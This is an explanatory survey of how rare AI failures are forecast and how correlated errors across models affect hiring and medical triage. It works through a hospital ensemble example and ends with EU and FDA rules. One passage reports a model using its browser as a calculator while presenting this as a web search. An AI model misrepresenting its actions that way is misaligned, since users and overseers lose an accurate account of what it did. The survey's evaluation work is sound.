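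The same line gives the behaviour frequency, the share of queries expected to exceed a given threshold. To estimate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate n queries, using the measured probabilities for ordinary queries and the line for the rarest ones.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest value approximately follows one of three patterns as the sample grows. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line on this scale. An analogy with how language models improve during training suggests that the Gumbel pattern applies here, so the main support for the method is how well its forecasts work.

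### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model generate up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 topics where models should not give out dangerous information. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against much larger sets. The comparison method, log-normal, fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, so it depends mostly on typical queries rather than the riskiest ones.

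The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude (1 is a factor of ten).

| Measure | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method was better on all three, but an error of 1.3 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 20. It was also less likely to make a model look too safe, underestimating worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

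Some forecasts were much worse than the average suggests. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The average error fell by 0.68 as the number of test queries rose from 100 to 1,000.

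Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked them for a key term. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because 100 to 500 samples per query are too few to measure very small probabilities, which leaves less room for large errors. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether worst-query risk would exceed 50%.

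The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The experiments guaranteed this by splitting one pool of generated queries into a test set and a larger set that stood in for deployment. Real users may ask about new things, and attackers switch approaches when one fails. The larger sets were also at most about 1,000 times the size of the test sets, while a popular service may handle billions of queries.

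### When the riskiest inputs are of a different kind

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all 11 models they tried. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude for a set of 2,050, only about eight times as many.

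They identify three sources of error:

- Chance affects which queries end up in the test. With the usual way of fitting the line, this tends to make the forecast too high.
- The true relationship may be curved, which can make the forecast too high or too low.
- The test may contain no examples of a rare, risky kind of input. This makes the forecast too low.

The third problem can arise even if the test is a random sample of real use. Schwarzer and Niekum describe a model that fails on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion uses would include about 100. If the model's behavior on ordinary prompts is unrelated to its behavior on the rare ones, no forecast based on ordinary prompts can predict these failures.

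This may explain why the two studies found errors in opposite directions. Jones and colleagues' queries all came from a language model following similar instructions, so they probably contained few unusual kinds of input. Real prompts are more varied, so Schwarzer and Niekum's result is the better guide to real use, although it covers only one behaviour and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

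Their remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where the model must not reveal a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. It also made leaks much less likely, but only because the method blocks training changes that would raise the risk scores. Without that safeguard, the forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. A model can therefore become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, so evaluators need to report the level of risk along with the accuracy of the forecast.

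### Estimating rare failures directly

Other recent methods make rare failures happen more often during testing, then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues do this by altering a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each was 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, the estimated rate is 50 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to measure that rate.

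The method matched ordinary sampling's estimates using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's internals. Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues found that innocuous rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one query is a poor predictor of the probability for others.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model, not an altered one, and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. The "ensemble" here is a set of unfinished answers from one model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another direct method, whose estimates could be inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecast.

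Staged sampling needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial systems. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. They ran a set of prompts, kept the fraction with the longest answers, and generated variations on those prompts that produced answers at least as long. Then they repeated the process. If three rounds each keep the top 10%, and 20% of the final prompts reach the target length, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

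Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts were artificial strings of text, and the probabilities changed substantially when they generated the strings differently. They say the results are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

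OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares predicted and observed failure rates. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They used the share of replacements with a given kind of misbehaviour as their forecast of its rate after release. They forecast rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 without first looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They also made forecasts for earlier models whose results were already available.

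In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for the model using its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2. Over a million replies, that is 352 cases instead of the predicted 17.

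Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model would probably also produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that assumption on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but was no better overall.

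The simulation did better on the rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the simple assumption of no change on 8 of 11. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and choosing them afterwards guarantees that the simple assumption did badly. The simulation's real advantage is that it can predict the direction of a change, which it did correctly for 84% of the rates that changed this much.

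Williams and colleagues also tested the assumption that past conversations resemble future ones by having GPT-5.4 complete both older conversations and conversations from its own release. The change in conversations mattered less than differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. This is encouraging for forecasts between similar chatbots, but the data excluded business customers, and a major new feature could change what people ask for.

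Replaying conversations can't measure the rarest failures. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem risky, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a filter selects the riskiest 1% of conversations, and these contain all the failures. An overall failure rate of one in a million would then be one in 10,000 in the selected group, so replaying 100,000 of those conversations would produce about 10 failures. If the filter caught only half the failures, the estimate would be half the true rate, so the test also needs a sample of the conversations the filter left out. Even that sample would probably miss a failure that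 old conversations rarely trigger, such as one that depends on a tool the previous model didn't have.

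## When many organisations rely on similar models

Job applicants usually try several employers, and patients may see more than one doctor. If those employers or doctors use similar models, the models' errors can affect the same people, even though nobody combines the outputs.

The systemic failure rate is the share of people whom every model fails. It is the all-wrong rate, β, calculated over people instead of cases, so if the models fail independently, the expected rate is again the product of their separate failure rates. The systemic failure rate can't exceed the failure rate of the best model.

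Rejecting an applicant is a failure only if the applicant was suitable. Hiring studies often have no measure of suitability, so they report the exclusion rate, which is the share of people whom every employer rejects for any reason.

### Older commercial systems

Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, using test results from 2020 to 2022. The systems identified emotions in faces, recognised spoken commands or classified text as positive or negative. Each of the 11 datasets had results from three systems. The table shows four of the datasets, with the independent rates calculated from each system's failure rate.

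| Dataset | Best system's failure rate | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFNET (faces) | 27.7% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| WAIMAI (reviews) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

On all 11 datasets, the three systems all failed together, and all succeeded together, more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The size of the effect depends on how we measure it. On FLUENT, joint failures were more than 100 times as common as expected under independence, but the joint failure rate was only one percentage point higher than expected. On AFNET, joint failures were less than six times as common as expected, but the rate was almost 15 points higher. Evaluators should therefore report both the observed and expected rates, not only their ratio.

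Ambiguous cases caused only some of the overlap. On one set of faces, the systems failed together more often as human labellers disagreed more about the emotion. But they also failed together more often than expected on faces that every labeller agreed about.

Toups and colleagues also looked at who benefited when a system improved. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's error rate on WAIMAI fell by 2.5 percentage points. The table compares the errors Amazon's system made in 2020 with those it had fixed by 2021.

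| Other two systems | Share of Amazon's original errors | Share of the errors it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 34.1% | 64.7% |
| Both wrong | 36.7% | 11.6% |

Amazon's system fixed 78 cases that all three systems had failed, but it also began to fail 78 cases that the other two already failed, so the number of systemic failures didn't change. Across all the improvements in the study, cases that both other systems failed made up 27% of the errors a system could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix.

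This pattern shows that better accuracy in one system is weak evidence that fewer people get wrong results from every system. It doesn't show that developers neglected anyone, because the same pattern would appear if the shared errors were harder to fix or came from wrong labels.

In a smaller test, two models and two dermatologists judged whether skin lesions in 656 images were malignant. For the darkest skin tones, both models misjudged the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent. Skin-tone groups averaged about 220 images, so this difference represents only about 18 images. For the lightest skin tones, shared errors were 1.5 points less common than independence would predict. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did, though the overlap didn't differ significantly by skin tone. This is a reason not to assume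 that human judgments are independent.

### Evidence from real job applications

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) measured exclusion among real job applicants using records from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. The data cover 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, so the systems predate the study by several years. On average, the models recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications.

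Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The rejections overlapped partly because pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so a bad session could count against that person at several employers. In 42 cases, different companies also used the same model.

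For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The exclusion rate there was close to what would be expected if each company had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single provider.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally attractive, while real applicants differ in ability. Employers who could recognise ability would agree about real applicants more often than statistical independence predicts, even without algorithms. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicant quality, so they can't say how many of the excluded people would have done the jobs well.

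The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models to see what would have happened if everyone had applied everywhere. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models. In a more realistic version, people applied only to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had actually chosen. Each person then had to submit 25 applications to bring the exclusion rate below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

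Combining all the positions also hid racial disparities. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination if the difference is statistically significant. When the researchers checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions met both conditions for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

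### Language models as recruiters

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated a job market with real résumés and job descriptions. Twenty language models rated 60 résumés, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to its model. All the firms in a market were filling the same kind of job. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If each firm had picked its interviewees independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75 to the twentieth power, or 0.3%.

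However, a lower exclusion rate isn't always better. If every firm judged applicants perfectly, they would all interview the same top quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interview. If firms chose at random, almost every applicant would get an interview from at least one of them, but only because the decisions had nothing to do with suitability.

Firms that judge applicants well can all reject the same person more often than they would if their decisions were independent, even when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose half of all applicants suit a job. Each of three firms rejects 20% of the suitable applicants and 80% of the unsuitable ones, and the firms' decisions are independent within each group.

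| Applicants | Rejected by each firm | Rejected by all three, if independent | Rejected by all three, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 20% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Unsuitable | 80% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Everyone | 50% | 12.5% | 26.0% |

The exclusion rate among all applicants is about twice the independent rate, even though the firms' mistakes about suitable applicants are unrelated. An evaluator looking for shared mistakes should therefore calculate the rate among suitable applicants and compare it with the independent rate for that group. This requires a judgment of suitability that doesn't come from the models.

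Another approach is to change something about an applicant that shouldn't matter. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten openly available language models to choose between two invented job candidates. They kept the job history and skills the same but changed one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time.

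The researchers tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a program that predicts text into a useful assistant. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. The rate would be about 1% if each model were equally likely to favour either candidate, independently of the others, and about 50% if all ten always favoured the same candidate.

Much of the increase may reflect better judgment. After post-training, the models' choices depended more on how closely a candidate's skills, degree and previous job titles matched the vacancy. But the models also became less favourable to older candidates. The exclusion rate averaged 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. This gap can't come from differences in skills or experience, because the researchers held those constant.

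Bone and colleagues used short synthetic profiles and fairly small models, so the exact rates may not apply to real recruitment. They also judged matches only by how similar the wording of the profile was to that of the vacancy, which is a rough guide to who would do the job well.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers use the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing a hiring algorithm can lower the total quality of the people firms hire, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own evaluator.

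Suppose two firms each hire one person, in random order, and one candidate is outstanding. If that candidate is still available, a firm's own evaluator chooses them 60% of the time, independently of the other firm. A shared algorithm ranks the outstanding candidate first 66% of the time and second 15% of the time. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring that candidate.

| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
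|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 42.0% | 40.2% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | at least 46.2% | 40.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm uses. But when both use it, each has a 40.5% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 42% when both use their own evaluators. The chance that either firm hires that candidate falls from 84% to 81%.

The loss comes from the second firm's choice. With separate evaluators, that firm makes a fresh judgment about the remaining candidates, whereas with a shared ranking it takes the next name on the list, so a mistake in the ranking affects both firms. An algorithm that is accurate enough would still produce better hires than the separate evaluators.

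The two firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model always hire two people between them, so their argument concerns the quality of the people hired, not the number excluded. The loss from monoculture may also be modest. For a related model, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that setting.

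### Why applicants may benefit from a shared model

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) challenges the idea that a shared algorithm leaves more people without jobs. If 1,000 people compete for 500 jobs and every job gets filled, 500 people don't get one whichever algorithms the firms use, though the algorithms affect which 500.

In one model of hiring, each firm makes offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. If the firms share an algorithm, anyone above the cutoff at one firm is above it at every firm, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. When firms evaluate applicants separately, an applicant may pass the cutoff at only a few and have to accept a less attractive job. Judged by how much they like the jobs they get, applicants are better off on average with a shared algorithm.

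Firms do worse with a shared score, however. With separate evaluations, a strong applicant has many chances to get a high score, and as the number of firms grows, the market comes close to hiring only the best applicants, provided that very large scoring errors are rare enough. With a shared score, a single mistake can shut a strong applicant out of every job. They might reasonably prefer separate evaluations, even with a lower chance of getting their favourite job.

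*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested these predictions with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one job. When every firm used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, but applying widely helped applicants less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about twice as likely to get a job when the firms shared a model, and about seven times as likely when the firms chose at random.

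Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all shared a single model, as the theory predicts. The best results came from using the latest model from each of five companies. These models made more similar errors than a random mix of models did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

### When the number of jobs isn't fixed

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics confuse being screened out with being left jobless. If one firm hires its top candidate, the next firm can hire the runner-up, even if both use the same ranking. They think an interview has little value for someone who doesn't get the job, apart from benefits such as practice and encouragement.

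Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single algorithm could combine the scores of many different ones, which would make it an ensemble in the usual sense. All the firms would then share an algorithm without losing the information that separate evaluations provide, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

The argument depends on firms filling their jobs. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) studies a market in which firms all choose at once whom to interview and have only one round. If they all pursue the same applicants, some firms may hire nobody. Results improve considerably when firms take this competition into account instead of just following the algorithm's ranking.

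It also doesn't carry over to most medical diagnosis. If the models at three clinics all miss the same patient's melanoma, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result. The systemic failure rate is therefore a more direct measure of harm in medicine than in hiring. When the models miss different patients, a second opinion can catch the mistake.

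## Setting pass conditions and testing them

Suppose a hospital runs an online service where patients describe their symptoms and a model, A, recommends either seeking urgent care or waiting. The hospital is considering adding models B and C and following the majority vote. The numbers in this example are made up, but the same steps apply to a real release decision.

### Writing the conditions first

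Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence gathered under those conditions. The hospital can settle the definition and conditions in a written plan before anyone sees a result.

| Item | What the hospital decides |
|---|---|
| High-risk error | Telling a patient with a serious condition to wait |
| Ordinary error | Sending a patient to urgent care who could have waited |
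| Volume of use | 50,000 patients a year |
| Combination rule | Majority vote of A, B and C |
| Best member | The most accurate of the three on 500 earlier cases |
| Ceiling on harm | High-risk errors on less than 1% of cases, at 95% confidence |
| Gain needed | Accuracy at least 1 percentage point above the best member, at 95% confidence |

The ceiling on high-risk errors is based on the hospital's telephone nurses, who wrongly tell about 1% of callers to wait. It allows 500 high-risk errors a year. The required gain in accuracy reflects the cost of running three models instead of one. The ensemble has to meet both conditions, so higher accuracy can't make up for too many high-risk errors.

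The hospital can't assume that a vote will be more accurate than the best member of the group. Chen formed all 455 sets of three from 15 models. On average, the majority vote scored 2 points below the best member on a mix of easier tests and 10 points below on a harder one. Chen identified the best member by its score on the same test questions, so part of the shortfall may be luck.

The hospital avoids this problem by choosing the best member on the 500 earlier cases, where A comes first. A's lead there could also be luck, but A is the model the hospital would use if it rejected the ensemble, so it is the right one to compare with.

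### How many cases to test

High-risk errors are rare, so the ceiling on harm largely determines how large the test must be. The standard tool for rare events is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. Its 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a test would produce as few errors as were observed, or fewer, only 5% of the time. The hospital can use this limit to work out how many high-risk errors it can accept in a test of a given size.

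| Cases in the test | Most high-risk errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% |
| 4,000 | 29 | 98% |

A system whose true rate was exactly 1% would pass any of these tests less than 5% of the time. The larger tests mainly make good systems less likely to fail through bad luck. The hospital chooses 2,000 cases at random from recent use, and its doctors determine that 200 of the patients had serious conditions.

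The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, is unreliable when failures are rare. With no failures, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. Each of the 130 science questions was answered correctly by at least one model, but Chen's exact interval for the all-wrong rate still reached about 3%. All the models failed on 5 of the 63 programming problems, which gives an exact interval of 2.6% to 17.6%, compared with 1.3% to 14.6% from the familiar formula.

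### The ensemble passes on accuracy and fails on harm

| | Model A | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 94% |
| Ordinary errors | 150 | 98 |
| High-risk errors | 10 | 22 |
| High-risk error rate | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 95% upper limit on that rate | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| High-risk errors expected in a year | 250 | 550 |

A and the ensemble answered the same 2,000 cases, so the difference in their accuracy depends only on the cases that one got right and the other got wrong. The ensemble was right on 70 of these 100 cases, and A was right on the other 30.

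McNemar's test compares these two counts. If the systems were equally accurate, each would be right on about half of the 100 cases. A split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 would happen by chance less than 1 time in 10,000, so the ensemble is almost certainly more accurate.

The hospital also required a gain of at least one point, and McNemar's test doesn't measure the size of the gain. If the ensemble alone is right on b cases and A alone is right on c, out of n cases in total, then

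gain = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n.

The gain is 2 points with a standard error of 0.5 points, so the 95% lower limit is 1.2 points. The ensemble therefore meets the accuracy condition. If the evaluator had treated the results as coming from two separate groups of patients, the standard error would have been 0.8 points and the lower limit 0.7, and the ensemble would have failed.

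The same test works for high-risk errors. The ensemble alone made 14 of them, A alone made 2, and both systems made the other 8. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur by chance about one time in 240, so the ensemble is probably more dangerous than A. Its 22 high-risk errors are also well above the 12 that the plan allows.

This happened because A correctly identified all 14 patients as urgent, but B and C both missed them and outvoted A.

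### What to do after a failed test

The hospital should keep using A, which meets the ceiling with 10 high-risk errors. It shouldn't raise the ceiling to let the ensemble pass, or look for a severity weight that makes the ensemble score better than A. The ensemble makes 52 fewer ordinary errors than A but 12 more high-risk ones, so the two do equal harm if each high-risk error counts as 4.3 ordinary ones. Someone who wanted to release the ensemble could choose a weight of 4 after seeing the results and claim that the ensemble does less harm.

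The evaluator can then use the stored answers to see how other combination rules would have done.

| Rule | High-risk errors | Ordinary errors | Cases for a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use A alone | 10 | 150 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 22 | 98 | 0 |
| Urgent if any model says so | 6 | 326 | 0 |
| A nurse decides whenever the models disagree | 6 | 44 | 310 |

The last row looks like the most promising option, but it assumes that the nurses are always right, and they would have to review about 7,750 patients a year. Sending a patient to urgent care whenever any model recommends it would more than double A's unnecessary referrals.

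The hospital needs to run another test before it releases a different system based on these figures. The evaluator chose the new rules after seeing where the majority vote failed, so the same 2,000 cases can't provide a fair test of them. The next test needs new cases, the same ceiling, and real nurses whose mistakes count toward the result.

A nurse can't catch an error when all three models agree, so this rule also needs a limit on joint failures. Suppose the hospital requires that all three models miss the same serious condition in less than 0.5% of cases. If no such failures occur, the test needs 598 cases to support this limit at 95% confidence, because 0.995 to the 598th power is just under 5%. With one failure, it needs 947. The original test found six in 2,000 cases, which gives an upper bound of 0.59%, so it doesn't show that the models meet the requirement.

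A team can use the all-wrong rate, counting both kinds of error, to check quickly whether to continue with an ensemble. All three models were wrong on 50 of the 2,000 cases, so an ideal selector would score 97.5%, 5.5 points above model A. Chen recommends using the lower confidence limit for the all-wrong rate to allow for sampling error, which raises the largest plausible gain here to about 6 points. A team that needed a gain of 7 points to justify the cost could stop without building or testing any more combination rules.

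### Results by subgroup

The hospital's plan also lists the subgroups of patients that the evaluator will check separately. One of these is patients over 80.

| Patients with serious conditions | A told to wait | Ensemble told to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80 (50 patients) | 3 (6%) | 12 (24%) |
| 80 and under (150 patients) | 7 (5%) | 10 (7%) |

Most of the ensemble's extra high-risk errors affect older patients. The exact 95% interval for its miss rate is about 13% to 38% among older patients and 3% to 12% among the others. To use the ensemble only for people aged 80 and under, the hospital would need a new test on that population, because the 1% ceiling applied to all patients.

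A subgroup with no errors may be too small to support a claim of safety. If the ensemble had missed none of the 50 older patients, its true miss rate among them could still have been as high as 5.8%.

Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms. If 20 independent subgroups each have a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't real, the chance that at least one will is 64%. Fortuna and Bertalanič faced a similar problem when they tested six changes to the prompts given to teams of agents, so they chose the main comparison before scoring and adjusted the results for the number of comparisons. Giving each agent different instructions seemed to reduce the team's error, but the improvement was not statistically significant after the adjustment.

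An evaluator can reasonably be less strict about warnings of harm. A difference that isn't significant after such an adjustment could still justify testing more patients from that group before release.

### Mistakes in the grading

A grading program often has to extract a model's choice from a longer answer. Chen's early grading program looked for the first letter of the answer, so it misread models that wrote at length. Its error was 26 points for Llama-4-Maverick and averaged 5 points across the models. A 5-point error could easily hide or reverse the hospital's 2-point gain.

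Chen had saved the models' full answers, so regrading them required no new model runs. The hospital should save full answers too. Someone should also read every answer that the program couldn't interpret and a separate random sample of answers from each model, because a program can work well on two models and fail on the third.

Errors in the answer key are harder to notice because they can look like mistakes that every model shares. In their study of numerical estimates, Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key.

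Doctors should therefore recheck every case that all the models got wrong and every case on which A and the ensemble differ. They shouldn't know which system gave which answer. Rechecking only the ensemble's errors would bias the comparison, since it could remove errors from the ensemble's total but not from A's. They should also recheck a random sample of the cases that both systems seem to have got right, because the doctors who wrote the answer key may have made the same mistake as the models.

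In this example, the ensemble could meet the ceiling only if at least 10 of its 22 high-risk errors turned out to be labelling mistakes. Finding two or three such mistakes wouldn't change the decision, but if the doctors find eight or nine, the labels are too unreliable to support any decision.

The hospital's model gives one of two answers, which a simple program can grade. If it gave written advice, the hospital might use another language model as the grader. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that such graders overrate weaker models that share their mistakes. It also found that they underrate models more accurate than themselves, because they reject correct answers to questions the graders themselves get wrong.

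The study recommends measuring the grader's mistakes separately for each model it grades, using cases with known answers. The evaluator can then correct the error rate:

true error rate = (share of answers flagged − share of correct answers flagged) ÷ (share of errors flagged − share of correct answers flagged).

Suppose a grader flags 5% of the answers from each of two models, and wrongly flags 1% of each model's correct answers. It catches 95% of one model's errors but only 75% of the other's, perhaps because the same company made the grader and the second model. The true error rates are then 4.3% and 5.4%, although the models appeared equally accurate.

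This correction works for an average error rate, but it doesn't show which answers the grader misjudged. An evaluator counting joint failures or high-risk errors needs correct grades for individual cases, so people should check those cases directly.

### When one model changes

If B's developer releases an update that raises B's accuracy from 91% to 93%, the vote of the hospital's ensemble could still get worse.

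| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Cases only B gets wrong | 80 | 10 |
| Cases only C gets wrong | 90 | 60 |
| Cases only B and C get wrong | 30 | 60 |
| B's accuracy | 91% | 93% |
| Majority vote's accuracy | 94% | 92.5% |

The update fixes 70 errors that A and C were already outvoting. It also introduces 30 errors on cases that C gets wrong, where B and C now outvote A. All earlier figures for joint failures involving B are out of date, even though A and C haven't changed.

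Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retesting the parts it affects. Here the hospital can rerun B on the 2,000 stored cases and combine its new answers with the saved answers from A and C. This takes much less computation than rerunning all three models, but the evaluator has to recalculate the whole ensemble's results.

The stored cases become less useful each time the hospital uses them to choose a model or adjust a prompt. After several rounds, the system may fit those 2,000 cases better than it fits new patients. The hospital should keep adding recent cases and reserve some that nobody uses until the final decision.

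A company can change a model it serves over the internet without telling customers, or the hospital's patients may start describing new symptoms. Pan and colleagues list errors on sentinel cases, a fixed set that a team runs regularly, as one sign of drift. Because the set is fixed, it can reveal a change in the model's answers but not in the patients, so the hospital also needs to label a sample of new cases.

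### What official rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems are a legal category that includes certain listed uses and AI in some regulated products. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

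Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, doesn't name the metrics that providers have to use, and doesn't require them to measure joint failure. It allows providers to make a system robust through redundancy, such as a backup, but doesn't require them to show that the backup works on the cases where the main system fails. The hospital's supplier could declare 94% accuracy for the ensemble without mentioning that the ensemble makes more than twice as many high-risk errors as A.

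Other parts of the Act may reveal those errors. According to *Testing Times Ahead*, a guide from Armilla AI, which sells AI assessments, Article 9 requires providers to manage risks using metrics and thresholds they define in advance. The hospital's plan does this, but Article 9, as described there, does not require any of the metrics to cover joint failure.

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. A system already in use before that date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing a member of an ensemble might count as a significant change.

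The delay gives Europe's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains. For now, the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* recommends an international specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022, as an overview of metrics for systems that sort inputs into categories. These metrics can help a provider report a system's performance, but the provider must still decide which errors matter most and how many are acceptable.

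The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on planned updates to medical devices that use AI. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, a change control plan describes which changes the manufacturer will make to the device and how it will assess them. For an ensemble, the manufacturer could use the plan to commit to recalculating joint failures whenever one of the models changes.

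The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a draft in July 2026. The law firm Hogan Lovells says in *AI as health care* that the FDA increasingly expects developers to test performance across representative groups of patients and to monitor devices for drift after release. This supports checking subgroups and repeating tests, as the hospital does. But FDA guidance isn't legally binding, so neither document can by itself require a manufacturer to measure how often its models fail together.
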